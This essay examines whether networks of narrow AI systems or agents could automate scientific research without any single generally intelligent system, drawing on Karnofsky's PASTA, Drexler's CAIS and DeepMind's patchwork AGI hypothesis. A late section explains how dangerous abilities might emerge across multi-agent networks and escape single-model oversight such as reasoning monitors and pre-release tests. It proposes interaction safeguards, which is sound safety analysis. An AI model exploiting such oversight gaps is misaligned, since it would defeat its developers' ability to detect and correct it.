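# Whether a collection of AI systems could automate science and technology (PASTA) without any one of them being generally intelligent

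## What PASTA is and what counts as a collection

PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, is a hypothetical form of AI that would do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Holden Karnofsky introduced the name in a 2021 blog post, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he chose to forecast when PASTA would be developed. He added in a parenthesis that PASTA could be a single system or a collection of systems working together.

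Most discussion of advanced AI has been about a single machine that can do whatever a person can. If a group of more limited systems could automate research, the world might change just as much without anyone building that machine. The two questions are whether such a group could automate research and whether it would come before the single machine.

### Why the target was not AGI

Karnofsky had been using a broader term, transformative AI, for some years. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines it as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which any one of three developments would satisfy. The first is AI that can perform, unaided, every function of human scientists in developing the technology that drives such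 a transition. PASTA grew out of this clause. The second is AI that can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people. The third is a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition. The bar is very high in every case, and Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* separates the term from ordinary talk of "transformative technologies" or a fourth industrial revolution.

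Here artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single AI system able to do any task that people can routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), uses similar wording. The definition that Karnofsky quoted from Wikipedia in 2016 covered only intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect rather than by the kind of machine that produces it. Karnofsky thought that an AGI would probably be transformative, but he could also imagine AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to set off a second Scientific Revolution while lacking many other human abilities. He didn't want a forecast to ignore that possibility.

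By 2021 Karnofsky was describing PASTA as partly a way to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI. That baggage probably included the question of whether and when a machine might have human-like consciousness and emotions, which the earlier post sets aside. A forecaster can leave that question open and still ask when AI will do the work of a research laboratory. Karnofsky wrote that AGI was not required for this century to be the most important in history: "Something narrower - as PASTA ..."

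AI can be narrower than AGI in two ways. A system might cover a smaller range of tasks, for example by being superb at science and engineering but useless as a nurse. Or a group of systems might cover a very wide range while each member covers only part of it. Karnofsky's remark about AGI is mainly about the first way, and his parenthesis is about the second. Limiting a single system to research may not keep it from being general. Research draws on reading, planning, programming, persuading funders and noticing that an instrument is broken, and many people would call a system that did all of this general even if it couldn't work as a nurse. The group with no general member is the more contested case.

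In *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

### The feedback loop

Karnofsky singles out research because of an argument about population, which he makes in *The Duplicator*. The post is named after a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that copies whoever walks into it.

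In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and energy sources) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital yields. People supply labour and also have ideas, which raise productivity. In a society near subsistence, higher output feeds more children, who grow up and have ideas of their own. Models that include this link from output to population predict accelerating growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Karnofsky thinks this fits the past 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes that this is debatable.

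Over the last few hundred years the acceleration stopped. As people became richer they had fewer children (the demographic transition), so extra output no longer led to more people. The economy has kept doubling every few decades, but the number of people who can have ideas now limits its growth. A duplicator would restore the link between output and population, because extra output could again produce more people, and quickly.

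An example in the post shows how strong the effect is. It starts with 100 people who each make one unit of goods a year. Every ten units are enough to duplicate one person, and the 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. A year later, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total. If the number of ideas stays proportional to the population, output grows by 15.5% in the first year, about 33% in the ninth and about 97% in the fourteenth. Karnofsky's spreadsheet soon reached numbers too large to display. A version with steady exponential population growth ran for about a thousand years without this problem.

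The arithmetic optimistically assumes that each new idea is worth as much as the last. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that ideas may get harder to find. If they do, more minds will speed up progress only if their number grows faster than the difficulty. He also accepts that limits on matter and energy must eventually stop the process, but he thinks the economy could double every year or even every month before then.

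Karnofsky presents AI as a more practical duplicator. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* says simulated people could be copied instantly and accurately. PASTA could be too, since it would also be software. It could make temporary copies of itself and run them at different speeds. Some of its ideas would be for cheaper or better PASTA systems, so its research would lead to more researchers, who would do more research. Karnofsky mentions that such systems might also rewrite their own "minds" and set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway series of self-improvements. His argument doesn't depend on this, because it would be enough for PASTA to be as good as people at making more PASTA.

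Karnofsky's 2021 explanation for why computers had not already done this was that they helped with innovation but could not do everything involved in having new ideas and getting themselves copied more efficiently, so people remained the scarce input. A collection must therefore contain every function that invention needs, including whatever makes its members work together, and all of it has to be cheap to copy, though no single member has to be able to invent things. If people still perform one function, copying the rest adds to the work waiting for them. Karnofsky later named this need for near-complete automation as the weakest point in his series.

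### Four kinds of collection

A narrow system is an AI system built for one kind of task. *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (University of British Columbia, 2026) gives the examples of predicting protein structures and analysing medical images. It contrasts these with a system from the university's own researchers and colleagues at Sakana AI, the Vector Institute and Oxford, which comes up with a project, runs the experiments, writes the paper and evaluates the result. A general-purpose model, such as a language model behind a chatbot, is a single trained model that people can use for many kinds of task; whether any such model amounts to AGI is a separate question. An agent is a model that developers connect to tools, such as a web browser or a laboratory robot, and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task in many steps.

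In Karnofsky's sketch of how PASTA could come about, developers might train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers or critiquing blueprints, and then train "manager" AIs to allocate the work. "Judge" AIs might check papers for originality or errors, and their verdicts could help train an AI that writes original, correct papers. Other AIs might pick up generic human abilities and learn science from textbooks as a student does. He expected companies to build many systems for their own commercial reasons, without a master plan, until some set of them could do everything in research that used to require a person.

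That description covers arrangements that would behave quite differently in a laboratory. In a hypothetical project, a team wants an enzyme that digests polyester fibres in cold wastewater. The work involves reading the literature, choosing a starting enzyme, designing variants, making and testing them, and writing up the results. Halfway through, the team runs into a problem nobody had planned for, as the best variant works in clean water but fails in wastewater.

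Many narrow systems together could do much of the project. A search tool finds the papers, a structure predictor works out the shape of each variant, another program ranks the variants by likely stability, and a controller runs the robots that test them. Ordinary software passes the results from one to the next. But when the enzyme stops working, none of these programs is built to find out why. The collection can get past this problem only if someone has already built a tool for diagnosing failed enzymes, or if the collection can build one itself. The second possibility is central to the model of AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

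When specialised agents work under an orchestrator, they can pass the snag to it. An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent preparing a financial report delegates the search for news and filings to a second agent, the extraction of figures to a third and the trend analysis to a fourth, then assembles the answer. For the enzyme, the orchestrator would receive the bad result, ask the reading agent what wastewater contains and have the laboratory agent test the most likely causes one at a time. The specialists can stay quite limited. It's less clear that the orchestrator can, because one that re-plans sensibly for any project in any field seems fairly general itself.

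A thousand copies of one general-purpose model would have no fixed specialities and would divide the project by quantity, with each copy taking a batch of variants. When the wastewater result arrives, two hundred copies would pursue different explanations and others would try to refute them. Tomašev and colleagues see advantages in this sort of team because agents that share a base model are less likely to work at cross purposes, and a coordinator can in principle deal with each of them directly, without layers of management. But the copies lack variety. If the model has no grasp of protein chemistry, a thousand copies have very little more, although many attempts will sometimes turn up what one attempt misses. If a single copy, given enough time, could do this project and any other task that people routinely do, then every member of the collection is an AGI, and the collection can't show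 whether limited systems are enough. Copies of one model therefore belong in the discussion only as long as that model falls short of AGI.

People could also fill the gaps. The AI systems would read, design and analyse, while a technician prepares the samples, a plant manager grants access to the sewage, and a biochemist looks at a cloudy tube and suspects detergent. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this mixture as general intelligence "in a weaker sense" if people do only narrow, specialised or physical jobs and the AI systems set the objectives and coordinate the work. It would not be PASTA unless the human share were very small, because people can't be copied as AI systems can. It might still be very productive. Karnofsky allowed in 2016 that AI systems able to do research unaided might make faster progress alongside human researchers.

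Real systems will mix these arrangements. An orchestrator and its specialists may all run on the same model with different tools and instructions, and any of them may call a narrow system to predict a protein's shape. The line between a single system and a collection is also blurry, since a single neural network has parts too. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, points out that unless each service performs a specific, known task, one could call every lobe of the human brain a service. A workable rule is that something counts as a member of a collection if a developer could assign it an identifiable job and test how well it does that job separately. A structure predictor or one copy of a language model meets this condition, but a lobe of the brain does not.

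### Sufficiency and route

Whether a collection could automate research (sufficiency) is a separate question from whether a working collection would arrive before a single general system (route). A collection might be sufficient but arrive after AGI, when few developers would have a reason to assemble it. Or collections might arrive first and take over a great deal of skilled work, but fall short of full automation until a general system appears. The two questions also require different evidence. Sufficiency depends on whether research can be divided into pieces that limited systems can do, and whether the results can be combined into complete research. Route depends much more on costs and on what companies choose to build.

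Drexler lists the two claims as separate implications of his model: AGI agents are not necessary, and high-level AI services would precede them. Ngo is sympathetic to much of the route claim, including the idea that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he still expects unified agents to overtake those services.

Drexler argues that a growing set of bounded AI services could come to perform any task, including developing new services, without an AGI agent. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Ngo thinks the first strongly superhuman AGI is most likely to be a single agent with open-ended goals. Among the sceptics, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that automated AI research inside data centres would quickly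 produce superintelligence across all fields without deployment in the wider economy. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable.

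## The case that a set of limited AI services is enough

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* between 2016 and 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when the prevailing view was that advanced AI would be a single powerful agent that would set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own software. Drexler thought people who held this view were assuming that general ability must belong to one machine with its own goals. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), starts from what people use AI systems for.

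### What a service is

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated or another program, as when the perception software in a self-driving car serves the planning software. Each service typically delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. A translation job, for example, ends when the system returns the translated text. The job gives the translator no use for more computers or for influence over what people do with the translation.

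Services also use other services. One that designs aircraft would use others for structural analysis and aerodynamics, and some services do nothing except find, combine and supervise the rest. Drexler counts some agents as services, such as a robot that spends an afternoon tidying a warehouse. A system that writes software for such robots to order would also be a service. But he thinks developers can do without a single agent that has all these abilities, pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself.

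### Learning and doing

People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she already knows what to do. Drexler asks readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug. She could still solve hard problems, and nobody would say she was no longer intelligent.

In people, the ability to learn a task is hard to separate from the ability to perform it, but AI developers routinely separate the two. They train a model, then release a fixed version that doesn't change with use. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train a better model centrally and download it to every car.

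The programs that do the research don't each need to be able to learn a new field, because a few services that build other services can provide that ability. Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he points out that one program can build a capability into another without changing itself. The collection as a whole still needs to be able to learn, because research keeps producing results that nobody knew when the developers trained the models. A set of frozen services would fall behind unless the development services could extend it about as fast as a scientist absorbs a new result.

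### Faster AI development without a self-improving machine

Drexler's argument for accelerating progress assumes that advances in AI let people automate and speed up every human task, a bit at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI would let people automate and speed up those parts too.

AI development consists of jobs such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks (standard tests), searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires competence at everything. Suppose one program finds a better training algorithm. Engineers use it to train a better program for designing chips, and the new chips make the next search for algorithms faster. AI technology has then improved itself in a loose sense, without any program modifying itself. Drexler sees the same pattern in the AI research community, where loosely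 connected people advance the whole field.

In 2019 he could cite only modest examples. Programs had found better network designs, training settings and learning rules by searching within a range of options that people had set. He expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that testing those ideas faster would already speed up progress.

The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the opening supposition that AI can take over every human task. Those tasks include AI research, but the supposition doesn't settle what kind of AI takes over the last and hardest ones. It could be another specialised service or a system that qualifies as an AGI, and the argument about speed works equally well either way. Drexler's case against needing an AGI is that no single step of development requires universal competence. That doesn't cover the work between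 the steps, such as deciding which one comes next and recognising that a result makes no sense.

### How "comprehensive" replaces "general"

Drexler (2019) wrote in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, "The “C” in CAIS does the work of “G” in AGI". A general agent handles an unfamiliar request by learning how to do the task, while a comprehensive set of services builds a new service that can do it, and the client may never notice the difference. Drexler usually writes "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that the set comes ever closer to covering all tasks.

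He also sketched how requests might reach the right service without a manager that understands all of them. A trained network can turn a sentence or a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Similar items get arrows that point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows *a* and *b*, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and usually close to 0 for two random arrows in a space with many dimensions. If developers trained a network to place each task near the services that perform it well, a system could choose a service by looking up the task's neighbours.

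In this scheme, each service covers part of the space, and broader services cover larger parts. A request that falls in a gap goes to a slower and more expensive service that can train a new model for that kind of task. If that doesn't work, the request goes to services that can do AI research on the problem. The lookup is fast. Drexler cites a method that found the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million points within milliseconds, and Alibaba was already using it to recommend products.

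A lookup works well when somebody has described the task properly. In the wastewater project, though, the collection starts with only the observation that the enzyme has stopped working. Much of the job is finding out whether this calls for a chemist's tool, a new enzyme or a cleaner sample, and a list of neighbouring services doesn't show which is needed.

The 2019 report defines the "C" in CAIS (comprehensive AI services) as equivalent to the "G" in AGI. By that definition, anyone who thinks an AGI could offer something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, perhaps because they doubt that anyone could build it. That is fair, but the definition isn't evidence that anyone could assemble a comprehensive set of services from limited parts, which remains an open question.

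Karnofsky doesn't need the set of services to be comprehensive, since PASTA only has to cover research. Drexler's collection is general as a whole, as a network would be in what Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI. If the services never spread much beyond research, they would fall short of CAIS as Drexler describes it, but they could still achieve PASTA. The difference shrinks once the collection can build new services on request, because a collection that can build services for any research problem could probably build them for a lot of other work too.

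Karnofsky's PASTA requires more than Drexler's proposal in one respect, because it leaves people almost nothing to do, even in fields where the experiments involve patients. Drexler is happy for people to stay involved wherever that is useful, and he considers human guidance of applied projects part of what makes the result worth having. He thinks basic AI research could run with very little human guidance, since a new algorithm affects nobody until somebody applies it.

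### A research project run as an organisation

Drexler borrows the structure of human institutions for large undertakings. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his 2026 summary of two years of essays, describes planning teams that draw up alternatives, decision-makers who choose among them, and operational units that carry out bounded tasks. When monitoring reveals problems, the planners revise. AI systems could fill most of these roles, while people, with AI advice, would choose the plan. His 2019 report argued that AI services could divide up biomedical research in much the same way. A hypothetical project from that field shows how much each role demands.

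Suppose a group of hospitals wants a blood test that detects pancreatic cancer early. Several planning systems write competing proposals, such as testing for fragments of tumour DNA or for a telltale pattern of proteins. Separate critic systems look for faults. A critic might calculate that if one in 5,000 of the people screened has the disease, a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Both planners and critics need broad knowledge of cancer biology, laboratory methods, statistics, the cost of a trial and the likely reaction of a regulator, but they need not know about bridges or contract law.

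A panel of doctors, patients and funders then chooses the protein test. The system that explains the options to the panel probably needs the widest knowledge of any in the project, though it doesn't need to be able to run a laboratory. It has to account for why someone might prefer a slightly worse test that doesn't require a second hospital visit. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people approve and disapprove of, using material as varied as news, court records and science fiction.

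Narrow systems are most useful once the work starts. One program controls the robots that prepare the samples, another reads the protein measurements, and a statistical model learns to distinguish patients from healthy volunteers. Each has a budget and a deadline, and requires knowledge of only one instrument or type of data. Recruiting the volunteers requires broader knowledge, since they may ask about anything from needles to life insurance.

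The first results are excellent, so a narrow monitor that compares accuracy with a target raises no alarm. But the cancer samples have spent six years in a hospital freezer, while the volunteers gave blood last month, and the statistical model has learned to recognise old blood. Catching this would require knowing that proteins can degrade in storage and thinking to check the freezer records. A developer could easily write a narrow check for storage time, and a laboratory that had made this mistake once would do so, but nobody has a complete list of the checks a new project will need.

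The planners must now decide whether to correct for storage time, collect fresh samples or return to the DNA proposal. This requires as much breadth as the original planning, plus an understanding of what went wrong. If the correction requires a tool that doesn't exist, a development service builds one, which takes a lot of knowledge about training models but little about cancer.

Much of the daily work can therefore stay narrow, while the project needs breadth most when it deals with people or runs into a surprise. Drexler would probably reply that developers can split the broad jobs further. In his scheme for engineering design, one layer handles the conversation with the customer and another turns it into technical specifications. A loop beneath them generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. He expects real systems to be divided even more finely, because designing a circuit has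 little in common with designing an aircraft's structure.

Drexler's best evidence that a set of limited services can be enough is that human organisations do things no individual could do, such as sending spacecraft to the Moon. But every member of those organisations is a person who can usually think of something sensible to do when instructions run out, and it's hard to know how much of an organisation's success depends on this. Drexler also has some evidence from machines. In a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, a managing component sent pieces of sentences to a few small networks out of thousands, and these came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them specialities. The researchers trained the managing component and the small networks together as one network, so the result is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but much weaker evidence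 that separately built services would work together.

### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the report came out. Within a few years a single model could translate, summarise, converse and write code. In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He had even written that it was difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge, a remark that now looks mistaken.

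Drexler conceded that language models put broad abilities into one system, which he thought "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed and that somebody would probably build them. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says he has underexplored the question of when people might still want agents.

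He kept the claim about roles, writing that "generality facilitates specialization." Developers can fit a general model to a particular job through further training or just by giving it instructions, and the adapted model tends to be cheaper and more reliable at that job.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after the report, is more critical. It faults the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report could leave readers expecting companies to train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. The post acknowledges that Drexler may not have intended this, and the report does discuss adapting trained networks to similar tasks and describes a single Google model that translated between a dozen pairs of languages. Still, readers would not have guessed from the report how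 much a single model would soon be able to do. A commenter on the post argued that developers were already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit, which is close to Ngo's expectation that unified agents will overtake services.

By June 2025 Drexler had included large models in his scheme. *Orchestrating Intelligence* makes them the coordinators and treats generality as a speciality in itself. Smaller models do most of the detailed work, and Drexler argues for them on cost. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) times the amount of training text. The best use of a budget is to increase both together, so the computation grows as the square of the number of parameters. A model a tenth of the size therefore costs about a hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model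 with 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and they would process 10 to 100 times as much text per dollar.

By the same formula, a model a hundredth of the size trains on a hundredth as much text, so 10,000 of them would need a hundred times as much text as the large model. If they share the text instead, many of them will learn the same things, which wastes some of the extra capacity. Each one also has to learn grammar and everyday facts before it can learn any cardiology. Developers can avoid much of this duplication by adapting copies of one general model, but then building the specialists requires a general model.

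Drexler admits that specialisation has delivered little so far, and his explanation is plausible. Experts in cardiology or materials work in hospitals and universities, and few of them know how to train models. AI companies do, but they have concentrated on abilities they can judge themselves, notably programming. Training one model on everything was easier than bringing the two groups together, and it worked unexpectedly well. He expects AI assistants to guide the experts through training models and to take over coordinating the resulting models. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

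### Have compound systems become dominant?

Compound systems combine several components, and according to *Framework for a Hypercapable World* they "have become dominant". A footnote cites an older and weaker claim, from a February 2024 Berkeley AI Research post, that such systems were "increasingly" producing the best results. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes a rapid shift to orchestration across the industry, but its survey of that shift is one AI model's summary of another's report. Drexler hadn't checked it, and he tells readers not to cite the details as facts. Neither essay gives figures for how much AI work goes through compound systems, or for how often they beat a single model with the same resources.

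The claim also depends on what counts as compound. A chatbot with a search engine attached has more than one component, and so does Biomni. If that is enough, the claim may well be true of commercial products, but it would be poor evidence that limited systems are enough, since one large model may be reading the request, planning the work and judging the result. Evidence for the 2019 version of CAIS would have to come from specialists that contribute something the large model can't do alone. A program that predicts protein structures may well do this, but a second copy of the language model told to act as a critic often won't.

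### Large models in bounded jobs

Even in the 2019 report, Drexler allowed a service to know far more than its job might seem to require. To translate a chemistry textbook well, a system has to know some chemistry, and to translate a novel it may need to know the rules of cricket. He concluded that developers can limit a system's task through its training, inputs, budget and permissions without limiting its knowledge. A service can therefore be a large general-purpose model, and the same model could serve as planner, critic and laboratory assistant, with its memory cleared before each job.

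This supports Drexler's main claim that nobody needs an AGI *agent* with open-ended goals. For that claim, it doesn't matter whether the model used as a critic could also have run the hospital, as long as it only criticises. But it matters a great deal for whether a collection could automate research without a generally intelligent member, because a model given a narrow job keeps its other abilities.

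Everything Drexler says about bounded roles could therefore be true even if an AGI filled each role. As with the thousand copies of one model, whether a model is generally intelligent depends on how much it could do outside its role, given suitable tools and enough time.

Drexler suggests a way to keep the coordinator limited. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he writes that it needs to know what to ask for rather than the answers, so developers could filter its training data and let it consult specialists for the rest. But the same essay relies on large models for comprehension, keeping track of context and high-level reasoning, which are a large part of what makes a system general. Filtering the data would limit what the coordinator knows, but not necessarily how generally it can reason. For example, an intelligent person who had never heard of proteins could still ask a biochemist why the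 blood test was working so well, and then check the freezer records.

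## The case that general intelligence would appear first in a network

Drexler left open how general the coordinator of a set of services would have to be. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that agents with complementary skills could reach AGI together without any one of them having to be general. They consider this highly plausible and worry that people might not notice it at first.

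### How agents would combine

The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of AI models, which can reason at doctoral level about one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. If different agents have different gaps, a group may have fewer gaps than any of its members. An agent can pass a task to whichever agent does it best or has the right tool. When no agent can do the whole task, several can split it up or restate it. A group can also handle more text than fits into one model's working memory.

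Agents can do this only if they can find and understand one another. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, helps by connecting AI systems to sources of data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as better agents. With good directories, a network might not need a central orchestrator, since an agent drafting a contract could look up another that knows Brazilian employment law and buy its help. The network could become generally intelligent gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced an orchestrator that was much better at assigning work.

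Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the agents in their financial-report example can do something together that none of them can do alone. That is true of the agents as described, but they differ mainly in their tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could probably write the report. The example would be stronger if the agents had skills that a developer couldn't give another agent just by connecting a tool.

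Learning theory gives one reason to expect such differences. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single model trained on many tasks has to compromise between them. Suppose task *k* makes up a share α*ₖ* of the work and has ideal parameters θ*ₖ*. A model that uses the same parameters θ for every task does worse than a set of specialists by roughly ½ Σ α*ₖ*(θ − θ*ₖ*)ᵀ*Hₖ*(θ − θ*ₖ*), where *Hₖ* measures how quickly performance on task *k* falls as the parameters move away from θ*ₖ*.

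The specialists also need less data in this analysis. With *N* training examples, the error of a single learner covering a *D*-dimensional space shrinks like *N*^(−1/*D*), while the error of a specialist whose task has only *d* dimensions shrinks like *N*^(−1/*d*). For *D* = 20 and *d* = 4, halving the error takes about a million times as much data for the single learner and 16 times as much for the specialists.

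These results depend on assumptions that favour the specialists. They assume that the single learner can't use the structure that the specialists exploit, but large neural networks can learn a division of labour internally. A neural network with enough spare capacity may also find one set of parameters that works well for every task. The results also require the router to send almost every task to the right specialist, which is hard to imagine when the task is to find out why an enzyme has stopped working.

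### Cheap specialists and costly connections

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that economic incentives favour specialised models. The most capable model costs more than many jobs justify, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Demand would then produce a large variety of specialised models and better systems for directing work to them. In this account, AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents.

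How far this goes depends on the cost of deploying agents, which includes finding them, connecting them to a company's systems and checking their work. Suppose a general agent reviews a lease for $5 and a specialist does it for $1. The company will choose the specialist if setting it up and checking its work adds 50 cents, but the general agent if that adds $6. Tomašev and colleagues expect high costs to keep the network sparse and delay any general intelligence, while very low costs could lead to "hyper-adoption" faster than anyone can build safeguards. They also point out that electricity and computers lowered measured productivity at first, while companies paid to reorganise, and raised it later.

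Falling prices complicate the argument. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, cites an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023. After a tenfold fall, the two lease reviews would cost 50 cents and 10 cents. The specialist would then save only 40 cents, less than the 50 cents spent on arrangements. Specialists stay attractive only if arrangement costs fall about as quickly or the specialists do better work.

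The economic argument also gives little evidence about whether general intelligence would appear first in a network or in a single system. Companies would use cheap specialized systems even if one expensive model could do every job, but in that case general intelligence would already have appeared in a single system.

### A test for general intelligence in a network

The developer of a single AGI could give it standard tests. A network might become generally intelligent without a clear moment when this happens, so Tomašev and colleagues propose to judge it by what the group does. The network would have to "routinely solve tasks that no individual constituent agent can solve alone", across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions complete and how often new collaborations lead to new abilities. They could also map which agents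 work together and look for stable, busy clusters, or "intelligence cores".

Applying the test requires deciding what an agent can do alone. The agents in the financial example fail without one another's tools but might pass with them. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same tools and total budget as the group. The group's membership is also unclear, since agents can copy themselves, create sub-agents and disappear. And nobody has said how many domains are enough.

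Oddly, a network that passes the test may fail it after a company connects a much stronger model. The network can still do at least as much as before, but the new model may be able to do alone what used to take a group.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tried something similar on Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They required the group to do better than its best member would alone. They planted agents that looked like ordinary users, had them post tasks, then let the discussion develop. On very difficult exam questions, the group did far worse than individual frontier models. It rarely combined facts spread across a discussion, mainly because most posts got no reply, though the agents that did reply often combined them correctly. The group usually failed even to count in sequence.

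Moltbook's failure shows that having many agents is not enough, but it is weak evidence against the patchwork hypothesis because its agents had no shared task, no orchestrator and no payment for answering. Teams with a shared task can also fall short. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the expert was identified.

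In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) mapped the connections between AI agents on Moltbook using public records of 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments. They found that 93.5% of posts received no reply. A few popular accounts dominated the discussions, and commenters hardly answered one another. They concluded that the pattern of connections limits collective behaviour more than the agents' abilities do.

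Their experiments don't establish that. The pattern of interaction barely changed across 22 language models, but the researchers had fixed the rules for who talked to whom. The model evidently matters a lot, because under the same rules almost every agent adopted a proposed norm with some models and almost none did with another. A commercially useful patchwork would be more likely to form in private dealings between companies' agents, which would also be much harder to map.

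Changing the connections between systems could have sudden effects. In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) models agents that meet in pairs and choose to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. At equilibrium, agents that choose independently average 2.5, but agents with complementary roles, one going and the other deferring, average 4. Each agent's past choices give it a visible reputation, which reinforces its role by helping others predict what it will do.

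Stable roles form when the product of four quantities exceeds 1: how long reputations last, how much evidence agents can take in, how clearly the platform transmits that evidence, and how strong the shared conventions are. If the product is 0.9 and the platform starts transmitting evidence 20% more clearly, the product rises to 1.08. Roles then form although no agent has changed, and tests of individual agents would miss the shift. Puelma Touzel proposes watching how reputations vary across the population before the product reaches 1, which could give early warning that roles are about to form. But dividing into leaders and followers in a game with two moves is far from general intelligence.

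### When people are members

Tomašev and colleagues admit that including people may make the idea trivial, because people and AI systems together might easily reach general intelligence. Their weaker sense of patchwork AGI therefore limits people to narrow or physical jobs.

It is hard to tell from a request whether a job is narrow. An agent might ask a technician whether a tube is cloudy, or ask what she would try next. Each question fits in one message, but the second may leave the hardest part of the project to her. She also complicates the recognition test, since she can do many ordinary tasks that no AI member can do alone. Observers would have to exclude her when assessing what individual members can do, and then check that she isn't supplying the group's judgement.

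Elsewhere in the paper, Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature agent economy in which people mainly orchestrate and verify the work. Those jobs are broad, and a network that needed people to do them would fail even the weaker version of the test and would not be PASTA.

### Why safeguards for single models could miss it

Most safety methods depend on one developer being able to examine one system. The developer trains a model on people's ratings, monitors its written reasoning and tests it for dangerous abilities before release. Even if every agent in a network passed these checks, a dangerous ability could appear when agents from several companies began to work together. No single developer could test the whole system, and harm would be hard to trace to one decision. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards on the interactions as well, such as verified identities, records of transactions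 and automatic halts when activity surges.

### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argued in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026) that intelligence has always grown by combining minds. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on knowledge others had discovered, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any individual. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and his colleagues expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part and combine the results, and the copies could do the same.

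Proponents also cite evidence from inside single models. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to work through problems step by step, often resembles a conversation in which people with different views question and correct one another. Researchers strengthened this style and found that it accounts for part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to reason this way more often.

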